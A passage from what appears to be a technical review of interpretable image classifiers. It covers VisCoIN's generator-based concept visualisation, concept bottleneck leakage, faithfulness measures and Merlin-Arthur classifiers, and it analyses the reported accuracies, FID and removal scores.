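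The prototypes also provide a global explanation, and decoding them revealed a possible bias. Both the smiling and non-smiling prototypes looked female, and the model recognised smiles slightly less accurately in men (89.9%) than in women (91.1%). To produce sharp counterfactuals of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, however, Haselhoff and colleagues used a GAN. They placed their classifier inside StyleGAN, a large image generator that others had already trained on faces.

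## Showing learned concepts through a pretrained generator

A pretrained generator such as StyleGAN can also help show what a learned concept stands for. The images that score highest for an unnamed concept don't show which of their features matters. If the top five all show the same small bird on a branch, the concept could be the yellow head, the black wings, the branch or the species.

Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, tried to make the feature visible by optimisation. Their system, FLINT, trains a classifier together with an interpreter, a small network that computes concepts from the classifier's hidden layers and predicts the class from a weighted sum of them. The loss encourages each image to activate few concepts and different images to activate different ones, partly to keep the concepts from becoming a reordered copy of the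 class scores. With 36 concepts on CIFAR-10, fidelity was 93.2%, and the classifier's accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 84.7% for one trained alone.

To display a concept, FLINT starts with a dimmed copy of one of the images that score highest for it, then adjusts the pixels to raise the score further. The highest-scoring images for one CIFAR-10 concept showed white dogs, and the adjusted images emphasised the area around the eyes and nose. In a survey on concepts learned from line drawings, 20 people compared such images with written descriptions. They agreed with the researchers' descriptions in 77.5% of answers and rejected deliberately wrong ones in 83.7%.

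On larger photographs, the adjusted images fill with repeated patterns that people can hardly interpret. Parekh and a partly different team therefore replaced the optimisation with a generator in a new model called VisCoIN. They posted the paper in 2024 and revised it in 2025.

Parekh and colleagues criticise Garg and colleagues for training the GAN jointly with the classifier, which is difficult, and for never using the GAN to display the concepts. VisCoIN instead uses a pretrained generator and leaves it unchanged.

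This approach still requires training the generator. For cars, the team adapted an existing generator, which began to lose some viewpoints after 600,000 training images. They fixed this by using fewer mirrored images. Such a failure is easier to handle before the classifier's concepts depend on the generator, because it cannot disturb the concepts during training.

### From a photograph to concepts and back

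VisCoIN starts with two fixed networks, a classifier $f$ (a ResNet-50) and a generator $G$ (StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN for smaller datasets). A photograph of a bird, 256 by 256 pixels, first passes through $f$. A small network takes the output of three of its hidden layers and computes 256 concepts. Each concept is a 3-by-3 map of numbers that are zero or positive. The maps together are $\Phi(x)$, and VisCoIN uses them in two ways:

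$$g(x)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W^\top \operatorname{pool}(\Phi(x))\big), \qquad \tilde x = G(\Omega(\Phi(x)))$$

For the prediction $g(x)$, pooling keeps the largest of the nine numbers in each map. The output layer then computes a weighted sum of the 256 pooled values for each class, and the softmax turns these sums into probabilities.

The translator $\Omega$, which consists of single linear layers, converts the maps into a latent code, the list of numbers from which the generator produces the picture $\tilde x$. Training changes only the concept network, the output weights $W$ and the translator.

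Every prediction of $g$ passes through the concepts, so the concepts are on the decision path even though the backbone was trained first. The generator is not on that path, so removing it would leave every predicted label unchanged but take away the pictures that explain the concepts.

The pictures also contain information from outside the concepts. At this image size, StyleGAN2 takes 14 latent vectors as input, and the concepts supply only nine. The other five, which mainly control coarse layout and very fine detail, come from an extra representation that is not used in the prediction. Parekh and colleagues added it because the concepts alone gave worse reconstructions.

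### The training losses

The output-fidelity loss is the cross-entropy between the predictions of $g$ and $f$, with a weight of 0.5. Since it needs no true labels, half of each training batch can consist of generated images.

The reconstruction loss has four parts:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2^2 + \lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_1 + \beta\,\text{LPIPS}(\tilde x,x) + \gamma\,\text{CE}(f(\tilde x),f(x))$$

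The first two penalise squared and absolute differences between pixels. LPIPS compares the images using features from a pretrained network, which matches human judgements of similarity more closely. The last part is a cross-entropy that penalises the reconstruction if $f$ classifies it differently from the original. StylEx, a post-hoc method that trains a GAN to explain a classifier, uses a similar term.

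A sparsity penalty, the sum of all values in the concept maps, keeps most concepts inactive in any one image. An orthogonality loss encourages different concepts to use different features of the backbone. Without this loss, Parekh and colleagues more often saw several concepts capture the same thing about a class. A further penalty keeps the latent vectors close to their average for the generator, where it produces images reliably.

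The pretrained generator and the reconstruction loss are together meant to give the concepts a property that Parekh and colleagues call viewability. Concepts are viewable if the system can use them to rebuild a high-quality image that is close enough to the original for a person to relate changes in the rebuilt image to the photograph.

### Changing one concept

To explain a prediction, VisCoIN first ranks the concepts by relevance. A concept's contribution is its pooled value times its weight for the predicted class, and its relevance is that contribution divided by the largest absolute contribution. Suppose three concepts have values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2 for the predicted species. They contribute 3.0, 0.5 and −1.0, so their relevances are 1, 0.17 and −0.33, and the user would start with the first concept.

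The program then multiplies that concept's map by a factor $\lambda$, leaves everything else unchanged and draws the image again. Because the translator is linear, the latent code moves along a straight line:

$$w(\lambda) = w(1) + (\lambda-1)\,A_k\,\phi_k(x)$$

where $\phi_k(x)$ is the map of concept $k$ and $A_k$ contains the translator's weights for it. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the ordinary reconstruction, 0 removes the concept and 4 exaggerates it. If the concept is inactive in a photograph, its map is zero and multiplying it changes nothing, so the user has to choose photographs in which it is active.

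In one of the paper's examples, raising a concept makes the yellow on a bird's head stand out more, while the rest of the bird stays recognisable. A person compares the images and names the concept "yellow-coloured head". Subtracting one image from the other can help locate the change. Factors up to 3 or 4 worked well, but larger ones move the latent code so far from the average that the picture becomes unreliable.

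VisCoIN draws a new picture in one pass through the generator, while FLINT needs 1,000 optimisation steps. VisCoIN's pictures also look more natural. Its exaggerated bird images had an FID of 11.71, compared with 26.55 for FLINT's optimised ones. FID measures how much a set of images differs statistically from real photographs, so lower is better.

### Accuracy and image quality

Parekh and colleagues tested VisCoIN on classifying faces as young or old (CelebA-HQ), birds into 200 species (CUB-200) and cars into 196 models (Stanford Cars). They used 64 concepts for the faces and 256 for the birds and cars. The accuracies in the table are for predictions made from the concepts. The last two columns come from tests explained below.

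| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Removal score | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | FLINT | 87.25 | 0.533 | 30.45 | 0.254 | 82.6 |
| Faces | Sarkar and colleagues | 88.18 | 0.688 | 39.73 | 0.091 | 57.0 |
| Faces | VisCoIN | 87.71 | 0.405 | 8.55 | 0.267 | 85.5 |
| Birds | FLINT | 77.20 | 0.712 | 53.16 | 0.004 | 72.6 |
| Birds | Sarkar and colleagues | 51.76 | 0.750 | 51.15 | under 0.001 | 55.6 |
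| Birds | VisCoIN | 79.44 | 0.545 | 15.85 | 0.251 | 85.0 |
| Cars | FLINT | 75.95 | 0.697 | 64.16 | 0.001 | 70.0 |
| Cars | Sarkar and colleagues | 50.02 | 0.734 | 69.44 | under 0.001 | 54.9 |
| Cars | VisCoIN | 79.89 | 0.488 | 6.77 | 0.161 | 82.7 |

The original ResNet-50 reached 87.71% accuracy on faces, 80.56% on birds and 82.28% on cars. Predicting from concepts did not reduce accuracy on faces, but reduced it by about one point on birds and 2.4 points on cars.

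FLINT is the fairer baseline because it used the same fixed backbone, whereas the model of Sarkar and colleagues used a different backbone and mostly default settings. That model's 51.76% on birds is also well below the 61.49% concept accuracy that Sarkar and colleagues themselves reported, though they used 312 concepts.

FLINT's reconstructions have a lower squared error than VisCoIN's on all three datasets (0.113 versus 0.161 on birds), but they look much less like the photographs, as usually happens when a model is trained on pixel error alone.

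A good FID doesn't guarantee viewability either. When VisCoIN used 64 concepts for the birds instead of 256, its FID improved from 15.85 to 6.30, but its LPIPS worsened from 0.545 to 0.624. The generated birds were more realistic but looked less like the ones in the photographs.

The explanations can be long. On average, 27.1 concepts per bird species have a relevance above 0.2, compared with 10.2 for FLINT. When Parekh and colleagues restricted the output layer to the 16 most active concepts in each image, accuracy on birds fell from 79.44% to 59.28%. A user who looks at three or four concepts therefore sees only part of the calculation.

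### Removing the relevant concepts

Parekh and colleagues also tested whether the pictures contain what the prediction depends on. They set every concept with a relevance above a threshold to zero, regenerated the image and passed it back through VisCoIN. The score is the drop in the probability of the originally predicted class, compared with the unmodified reconstruction. They call this faithfulness, but "removal score" is more neutral. The table gives the median over 1,000 test images at a threshold of 0.1.

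On birds, the probability dropped by 0.251, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts lowered it by only 0.034. But the sparsity penalty probably left many of the random concepts inactive, so removing them could hardly change the image. Removing equally active concepts with low relevance would be a stricter control.

The comparison with FLINT is less informative. FLINT correctly classified only 4.5% of its reconstructions of birds, compared with 58% for VisCoIN. If the classifier gives the right species a probability of 0.01 on a blurred reconstruction, removing concepts can lower that probability by at most 0.01. FLINT's low score may reflect its decoder more than its concepts, which predicted the species correctly for 77.2% of the original photographs. VisCoIN's 58% is also about 21 points below its accuracy on the originals, so its reconstructions often lose something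 the classifier needs.

VisCoIN's score depends heavily on the last part of the reconstruction loss, as this experiment on birds shows (with a threshold of 0.2).

| Weight $\gamma$ | Removal score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.520 |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 0.146 | 0.545 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.607 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.634 |

Without this term, the reconstructions looked most like the photographs, yet removing the relevant concepts had almost no effect on how VisCoIN classified them. A reconstruction can therefore look right and still lack the details that determine the label. Parekh and colleagues suggest that if $\gamma$ is too high, the generator may add spurious features that the classifier responds to, making the reconstruction less similar to the photograph.

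The prediction is a weighted sum of the concepts by construction, so none of this is needed to show that the concepts affect it. It is uncertain whether each picture accurately represents its concept.

### The concept or the generator's habits?

A change in the picture may go beyond what the concept detects. The concept network determines which features of a photograph raise the concept's score, but the translator, which is trained to make reconstructions as accurate as possible, learns what to draw when the score is high.

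Suppose a concept responds only to yellow heads, and most yellow-headed birds in the training data have black bodies. A translator that darkens the body whenever the concept is active will usually reconstruct the images better. Increasing the concept's activation would then make the head yellower and the body blacker, although body colour has no effect on the score. A user might wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to black bodies.

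The generator can introduce correlations from its training data into the visualisation. If old faces in that data often wear glasses, a change in the latent code that adds wrinkles may add glasses too. Parekh and colleagues also point out that a concept for a feature the generator cannot produce will be difficult to visualise.

Their consistency test covers only part of this problem. For each concept, they took 100 photographs in which it was highly active and generated two versions of each, one with the concept at zero and one with it at twice its highest value. They then tested whether a simple classifier could tell the versions apart on new photographs, where guessing would be right half the time. On birds, the classifier's accuracy was 85.0% for VisCoIN and 72.6% for FLINT. This shows that raising a concept has a similar effect on different birds, but a concept that always changes two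 features at once would also score well.

Some learned concepts change more than one feature at once. One face concept increases both squinting and beard. When Parekh and colleagues replaced StyleGAN2 with ProgressiveGAN, an older generator, one concept changed both smiles and hair length. Yet ProgressiveGAN scored higher on consistency (93.8% compared with 85.5%) and on the removal test (0.37 compared with 0.171, at a threshold of 0.2). They think its stronger changes to the image may explain both scores. They still preferred StyleGAN2 because its reconstructions were closer to the photographs.

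Another test used a separate network that recognises 312 labelled attributes of birds. For each concept, Parekh and colleagues found the attribute that increased most often when they raised the concept. On average, this attribute's predicted probability rose by more than 0.1 in 64.4% of the relevant images, compared with 39.6% for FLINT. The test connects the changes to features that people can name, but it counts only the best of 312 attributes for each concept and ignores other changes.

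A more direct test would edit the photograph instead of the latent code. One could paste only the yellower head into the original, then only the blacker body, and measure the concept's score each time. If only the head raised the score, the blacker body would be a side effect of how the generator draws the image. Moving the latent code the same distance in random directions would also show which changes the generator tends to make regardless of the concept. The paper reports neither test.

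It also reports no user study, unlike the FLINT paper, so there is no direct evidence that these pictures help people understand the classifier better. Parekh and colleagues argue that pictures are useful even when a language model has named the concepts. A name such as "loyal" for a dog may refer to nothing visible, and without a picture it is hard to check whether the network detects what the name describes. They leave a human study comparing text with pictures to future work.

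### Other generators and classifiers

VisCoIN also works with generators that are not GANs. Parekh and colleagues used a variational autoencoder on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothes. VisCoIN was more accurate than FLINT (88.06% compared with 86.41%), but their reconstruction errors were nearly the same (0.029 and 0.031) and FLINT's consistency was slightly higher. A pretrained generator helps less here because an ordinary decoder can reconstruct such simple images well enough.

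A stronger classifier improves accuracy but not necessarily the pictures. Using a Vision Transformer as the backbone raised accuracy on birds from 79.44% to 85.86%, but LPIPS worsened slightly and the removal score fell from 0.146 to 0.081. Parekh and colleagues believe using more of the transformer's internal layers could help.

### Generators with concepts inside them

Some research with a similar vocabulary explains how a generator makes an image, and there may be no classifier to explain. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, put a layer of labelled concepts inside the generator. For each concept, such as "smiling", the layer computes one embedding for its presence, $w_i^+$, and one for its absence, $w_i^-$. It also estimates the probability $\hat c_i$ that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

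$$w_i = \hat c_i\,w_i^+ + (1-\hat c_i)\,w_i^-$$

A user can set $\hat c_i$ to 1 to request a smile. No list of concepts covers everything in a face, so another embedding represents the rest. A loss pushes this embedding to be orthogonal to the known concepts so that it doesn't contain a second copy of "smiling" that the user can't control.

To measure control, Ismail and colleagues generated faces without a given concept, switched the concept on, and used a separate classifier to check whether it appeared. With eight concepts, it appeared in 25.6% of cases for their GAN and 8.7% for an ordinary conditional GAN. With 40 concepts, the figures were 23.1% and 2.9%. Their GAN did much better, but still failed to produce the requested concept about three times out of four.

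*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pretrained generator fixed, as VisCoIN does, and inserts a small autoencoder between two of the generator's layers, with concepts in the middle. A separate image classifier labels the generated images, so training needs no real photographs. In the paper's comparison on faces, switching a concept succeeded in 47.3% of cases, compared with 25.6% for the method of Ismail and colleagues. Training with StyleGAN2 took 14 GPU-hours, compared with 50 for the older method. The 25.6% is a published figure, and Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce the older model to measure its concept accuracy, so the two success rates may not come from identical conditions.

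Kulkarni and colleagues call their method post-hoc because the generator already exists, but every image from the modified generator still passes through the concept layer. A second version only reads the concepts and searches for a small change to the latent code that would produce the desired ones. It succeeds more often (51.1%), but the concepts are no longer used to make the image, and the researchers do not count this version as inherently interpretable.

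In *Concept-Guided GAN with Disentangled Representations for Explainable Plant Disease Image Synthesis*, Shams Khoozani, Md Sabri and colleagues describe CXAI-GAN, which generates pictures of diseased leaves. It has separate codes for leaf shape, surface texture and disease pattern, each computed from a version of a leaf photograph that isolates that property. A plant scientist could in principle change the disease pattern while keeping the leaf's shape and texture the same.

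The main practical test used the generated images to train an ordinary classifier to distinguish two similar grape diseases, esca and black rot. Accuracy on black rot was 86.7% with real training images, 93.3% with real and generated images, and 96.7% with generated images alone. The paper's conclusion attributes the ten-point gain to adding generated images to real ones, but that combination gained only 6.6 points. The percentages would fit a test set of 30 leaves per disease, in which case a ten-point gain would mean three more leaves classified correctly.

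The quality measures compare generated leaves with real ones. They don't test whether changing one code affects the other two properties, which matters most for the claim of separate control. The classifier remains unexplained, and Shams Khoozani and colleagues haven't yet built the system in which experts would guide the generation.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, have overtaken GANs in most image generation, but they have been slower to take over the GAN's role in VisCoIN. Parekh and colleagues want a generator that draws realistic images, has a latent code much smaller than the image, and changes the image meaningfully when the code moves in some direction. Many latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the image, meet the first two requirements. The third is the obstacle, because it is still hard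 to design a translator that turns a change in one concept into a simple, meaningful change in a diffusion model's output. No diffusion version of VisCoIN seems to have appeared by 2026.

Putting concepts inside a diffusion model is easier, but when Ismail and colleagues did so, switching on one of eight face concepts worked in only 13.8% of cases, about half the rate of their GAN. Kulkarni and colleagues also applied their method to a diffusion model and cut the training time from 240 GPU-hours to 29.5. *Exploiting Interpretable Capabilities with Concept-Enhanced Diffusion and Prototype Networks* (2024) uses no bottleneck and gives the diffusion model the full list of concepts, including those that should be absent. In research on text, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) discusses the split into known and unknown concepts as earlier work.

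For classifiers with built-in concepts, the main alternative to a GAN so far is to use no image generator. AnyBottle, for example, finds its concepts without generating images.

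## When a built-in explanation is faithful

A built-in explanation is faithful only if it describes what actually produced the prediction. Coming from the model itself does not make it faithful, and how far the design guarantees faithfulness depends on where the explanation sits in the model. Sarkar and colleagues report fidelity, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the model lead to the same label, only for their own model. In their view, the measure does not apply to self-explaining networks or concept bottleneck models, because the part that explains also makes the prediction.

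| Layout | Models | Effect of deleting the explaining part | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts on the decision path | Concept bottleneck models, VisCoIN's predictor | No label | What each concept score contains |
| Concepts on a side branch | The concept learner, with or without the GAN | Same label as before | Whether the label has the same reasons |
| Generated map on the decision path | Attri-Net | No label | How the generator arrived at the map |

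VisCoIN trains a concept-based predictor to imitate a fixed ResNet-50, so its place in the table depends on which network supplies the user's label. If the predictor does, the concepts are on the decision path. The concepts explain a label from the ResNet only as far as the two networks agree.

### When the side branch supports another label

For the concept learner with a GAN, accuracy figures alone show that the two branches often disagree. In the model that Garg and colleagues highlight for CIFAR-100, the output layer is right on 65.49% of the test images and the concept classifier on 45.05%. The output layer is therefore right and the concept classifier wrong on at least 20.44% of the images (65.49 − 45.05). This means that for at least 31% of the model's correct labels, the concepts support another class.

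The actual disagreement could be far greater. If the images that the two branches classified correctly overlapped as little as possible, both would be right on only 65.49 + 45.05 − 100 = 10.54% of images, and they could disagree on all the rest. The minimum disagreement for the earlier model without a GAN is 19.81%, so these figures are not evidence that the discriminator brought the branches closer together. Across the twelve GAN settings for CIFAR-100, the minimum ranges from 13.83% to 23.46%.

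Sarkar and colleagues measured fidelity and found that on ImageNet the explanation supports a different answer from the model's for 9.78% of images. The accuracies alone imply a disagreement of at least 5.4% or 6.4%, depending on which of the paper's two figures for concept accuracy is right, so this minimum can be well below the actual disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the minimum of 0.82% is close to the measured 0.89%.

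Training with concept labels lowered fidelity slightly, from 97.84% to 97.19% on the animal pictures and from 97.52% to 95.87% on the birds. This is probably because the concept scores then also have to match attributes that people chose, so they cannot match the output layer as closely.

A program could compare the two predictions for every image and withhold the explanation when they differ. This would take almost no extra computation, because the model can compute both anyway. But when the predictions agree, the comparison would not show whether the explanation is true.

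### Agreement without shared reasons

An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be false. Suppose every deer in a dataset stands in a forest and every ship is at sea. The backbone detects both antlers and green backgrounds. The output layer multiplies greenness by 3 to get the score for "deer", while the concept classifier multiplies the antler concept by 3. Greenness and the antler concept are both 1 in every deer photograph and 0 in every ship photograph, so the two scores match on every image. Fidelity is 100% and the fidelity loss is zero, but the explanation "antlers" is false for every deer because the output layer used the green background.

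A photograph of a deer on a beach would expose the difference, because the output layer would give "deer" a score of 0 and the concept classifier would give it a score of 3, but a test set from the same source contains no such photograph.

The design of the side branch offers some protection against unfaithful explanations. Both branches use the same representation, and if no non-linear step comes between the concept encoder and the concept classifier, both compute each class score as a weighted sum of the same numbers. If their scores matched on sufficiently varied images, their weights would have to match too. But images aren't varied enough when some properties always occur together, like antlers and forest here. Fidelity also compares only the labels, which is a weaker test than comparing the scores.

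### Concept scores that contain more than their names

Every prediction in a concept bottleneck model passes through the concept scores, so there is no second branch that could disagree. The scores can still carry extra information, because a knee either has bone spurs or doesn't, while a score can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose joint training leads to scores of 0.7 for knees with bone spurs and mild arthritis, and 0.9 for knees with bone spurs and severe arthritis. Both scores round to the correct answer, "present", but the label network can use the difference between them to distinguish mild from severe arthritis, which researchers call leakage.

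Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by giving the knee X-ray model only one concept at a time, which usually isn't enough to grade arthritis well. They compared the model's error with that of a network given the concept's true value. The table shows root mean square errors, with the range over the ten concepts in the middle column.

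| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and label trained jointly | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Concepts first, then label from predicted concepts | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Concepts and label trained independently | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Predicting the grade from the true value of the last of the ten concepts gives an error of 0.80, but using the joint model's score for that concept gives 0.44. This one supposed concept therefore predicts the grade almost as well as all ten do. With the other two kinds of training, the errors stay close to those from the true concepts, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended. On the X-rays, independent training gives a slightly higher error when the model has all ten concepts, 0.44 instead of 0.42.

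Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for the bird concepts. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs, even with independent training. This evidence is weaker, partly because they suspect that existing saliency methods don't suit concept bottlenecks. Also, all training birds of a species have the same attribute labels, so the beak can be as good a clue to the labelled leg colour as the legs are, in which case "leg colour" means "belongs to a species with legs of this colour".

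Training the concepts separately does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept values are always "no", so they can't help the second network, and its accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

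The scores still varied with how far each image lay from the network's boundary for "4" or "5", and this distance depends on the shape of the digit. The score for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images differ. That direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. A user of this model would read that a digit is odd because of its scores for "4" and "5", even though the digit is neither a 4 nor a 5.

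A missing concept makes leakage worse under joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues created data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two are true, and left one concept out. When the two remaining concepts are both true or both false, they determine the label. When only one is true, the label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Half of the positive cases and half of the negative cases are of this second kind, so a quarter of random positive-negative pairs can't be ranked. The best possible AUC from the two remaining concepts is therefore ¾ + ½ × ¼ = 0.875, but the bottleneck model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the concepts were unrelated in the data.

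Adding an unlabeled score meant to hold the missing concept did not prevent this. In a separate experiment on digits, making the concept scores uncorrelated did not prevent it either, because uncorrelated quantities can still contain information about each other.

### Removing and measuring leakage

One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before it reaches the label network. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) includes two synthetic tasks whose concept labels contain no information about the target. The label network still reached high accuracy with ordinary scores, but its accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing, with rounded ones.

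Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, go further and argue that rounded concepts, by definition, cannot leak if the label network trains independently on true concept values. Mahinpei and colleagues are more pessimistic because they found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about digit images. Both can be right, because ten yes-or-no concepts can distinguish 1,024 kinds of image, which may be enough to identify the class even if none of the concepts means anything to a person. Parisini and colleagues would not count this as leakage, since the true values contain the same information, but the explanation would be useless.

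Another remedy is to keep a richer representation for each concept but train an extra component to predict that representation from the concept's true value. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses this design, which should reduce how much other information the representation contains.

Parisini and colleagues also define leakage precisely. Their definition uses mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the task if

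$$I(\hat c_i;\,y) > I(c_i;\,y)$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the predicted score, $c_i$ the true value and $y$ the label. In a second form, interconcept leakage, the predicted concepts contain more information about each other than the true ones do.

One of Parisini and colleagues' test cases has two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is "yes" if either concept is true. If the concepts are independent coin flips, the uncertainty about the label is 0.81 bits. Learning that the first concept is true removes all of this uncertainty, while learning that it is false leaves 1 bit, because the label then depends on the second coin flip. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so knowing the first concept's actual value provides 0.31 bits about the label. A score for that concept that fully revealed the label would provide 0.81 bits, 0.5 more than it should. When Parisini and colleagues gave the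 concept labels little weight in training, the first concept's scores were distributed more like the label than like the concept.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four types of model, with one training run each. Task leakage was 0.052 for a plain concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which passes on a list of numbers for each concept. A model called ECBM had the lowest score, 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A side branch could get a low score for the same reason. Low leakage is therefore evidence of faithfulness only when the model uses the concepts to predict the label.

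*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage more simply, as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible with the true concepts, or zero if the result is negative. In the example with a missing concept, the best possible accuracy is 75%, so a model with 99% accuracy has a surplus of 24 points. But this measure can miss leakage when the model predicts its concepts badly. With all ten concepts, the joint X-ray model did much worse than the true concepts allow (0.42 against 0.16). Its surplus would be zero, although the same training produced a lot of leakage with single concepts.

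All of these measures need concept labels. VisCoIN and the models of Garg and colleagues have none, because a person names each concept after looking at pictures. If the score for "antlers" also rises with brown fur, the explanation misleads in the same way as one with leakage, but there is no true value to compare the score with.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is benign because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If nobody has labelled scales, for example, a model restricted to the labelled concepts will be bad at recognising reptiles. In the paper's experiment on birds, removing concepts hurt the models that limit leakage more than it hurt the others. The paper proposes allowing leakage but also training the model to predict well when a user sets all the concepts to their true values.

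Such corrections are a good test of whether concepts affect the label. A side branch fails this test because no correction changes the label the user receives. But a model can respond well to corrections and still use information that its explanation omits. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for yes-or-no concepts, because the label network then receives no other information, so the concepts fully account for its prediction even if the prediction is mistaken. Accepting leakage for the sake of accuracy may be reasonable, but leakage makes the explanation less faithful.

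### What completeness guarantees

The framework of Kůr and colleagues bounds the completeness error, the smallest possible error in computing the model's scores from the concepts, for the side branch as well as for decoders that rebuild the backbone's representation. In the side branch, the concept classifier is one way to compute these scores, so its error is an upper limit on the completeness error. If its squared differences from the output layer's scores, summed over the classes, average 0.04, the completeness error is at most the square root of that, 0.2. The fidelity loss of Garg and colleagues penalises the same differences, so reducing it also tightens this bound.

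But completeness does not guarantee faithfulness. In the forest example, the completeness error is zero because one can compute the output layer's score from the antler concept, even though the output layer never used that concept. A leaking bottleneck model also has a completeness error of zero, since its label network computes the prediction only from the scores it receives. Leakage can even help concepts pass this test, because it adds information about the label. Kůr and colleagues distinguish a concept's representation, which may be a list of numbers, from its activation, a single value between 0 and 1. Their guarantees apply to the representations, and a user who sees only the activations may have less information.

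They also consider whether the contributions of individual concepts, plus a constant, add up to the class score. Their bound on this attribution error has two parts, the error in the score after reconstruction and an additivity error. The additivity error is zero if the reconstructed score is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant. Otherwise the contributions can depend on how one calculates them. Suppose the score is the product of two concepts and both are 1. Removing either concept lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each seems to contribute 1, for a total of 2, even though the score is only 1. Starting from no concepts and adding either one leaves the score at 0, so each seems to contribute nothing. The last step of VisCoIN and Attri-Net avoids this problem because it is a weighted sum.

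### A true account of the last step only

The rest of Attri-Net is harder to explain, because a deep generator produces the map. Some text classifiers have a similar layout, known as explain-then-predict. For example, one network selects a few sentences from a film review, and another predicts from those sentences alone whether the review is positive. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues reserve the term "ante-hoc" for this layout in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (2024). They point out that its explanations show which input the classifier received, but not how the classifier used it.

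Attri-Net does better on that point because its final classifier is a weighted sum that anyone can check. But it has a different weakness in its generator, which can draw any change, whereas a text selector can only pass on sentences that are already there. The user can't see what in the X-ray led the generator to draw a given change.

Suppose hospitals use a portable scanner for their sickest patients, and it leaves a faint trace in the image. The generator might treat this trace as a sign of an enlarged heart and darken the heart's edges. The map would highlight the heart, correctly showing the pixels that the final classifier used. But it would be misleading about the decision as a whole, because without the trace the generator would have left the heart unchanged and the prediction would have been "healthy".

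### What the discriminator checks

The discriminator might not prevent this. It compares the changed X-ray with real X-rays of people without the disease, and a smaller heart makes the image look more like those X-rays. If the trace is too faint for the discriminator to detect, the adversarial loss does not penalise the generator for relying on it.

In the model of Garg and colleagues, the discriminator only distinguishes real images from generated ones, so it has even less to do with the explanation. The GAN terms of the loss depend on the backbone, the concept encoder, the generator and the discriminator, but not on either classifier. Changing the output layer's weights so that it labelled every deer "ship" would leave the GAN terms unchanged, so they cannot show whether the concepts explain the label.

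Herrewijnen and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A discriminator can make an explanation more plausible by making the generated images more realistic. This is a risk when the explanation is false, because a blurred image would give users a reason to doubt it.

### An adversary that attacks the explanation

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses an adversary for a different purpose. Its system has three components, named after a protocol in theoretical computer science. A selector, Merlin, picks a small part of the input, such as a few pixels. A classifier, Arthur, predicts the class from that part alone or outputs "don't know". The adversary is a second selector, Morgana, which picks parts that should lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur gets no information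 about which selector chose the part.

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code. Suppose each image shows either a boat or an island, and all of them contain both sea and sky. Merlin could select a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would then always be right, although neither patch reveals anything about the image's class. Morgana breaks the code by selecting sky from a picture of a boat, which makes Arthur predict "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to learn to answer "don't know" for sea and sky, and Merlin then has to select part of the boat.

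The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's selections. To measure it, take an image, let Merlin select a part, and find all images that contain this part. Precision is the share of them that belong to the same class as the first image, averaged over all first images. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the share of images on which Arthur fails to find the right class with Merlin's selection, and $\epsilon_s$ the share on which Morgana leads Arthur to the wrong class, each in the worse of the two classes. Then

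$$\text{precision} \ge 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

$B$ is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one. $\alpha$ compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on images where the same parts are available to both, and $\kappa$ measures a kind of correlation between parts. If $\epsilon_c$ is 0.05, $\epsilon_s$ is 0.02, and $B$, $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are all 1, precision is at least 0.93. For two equally common classes, the selected part then provides at least 0.63 of the 1 bit needed to determine the class. If $\kappa$ is 10 instead, the bound on precision falls to 0.78.

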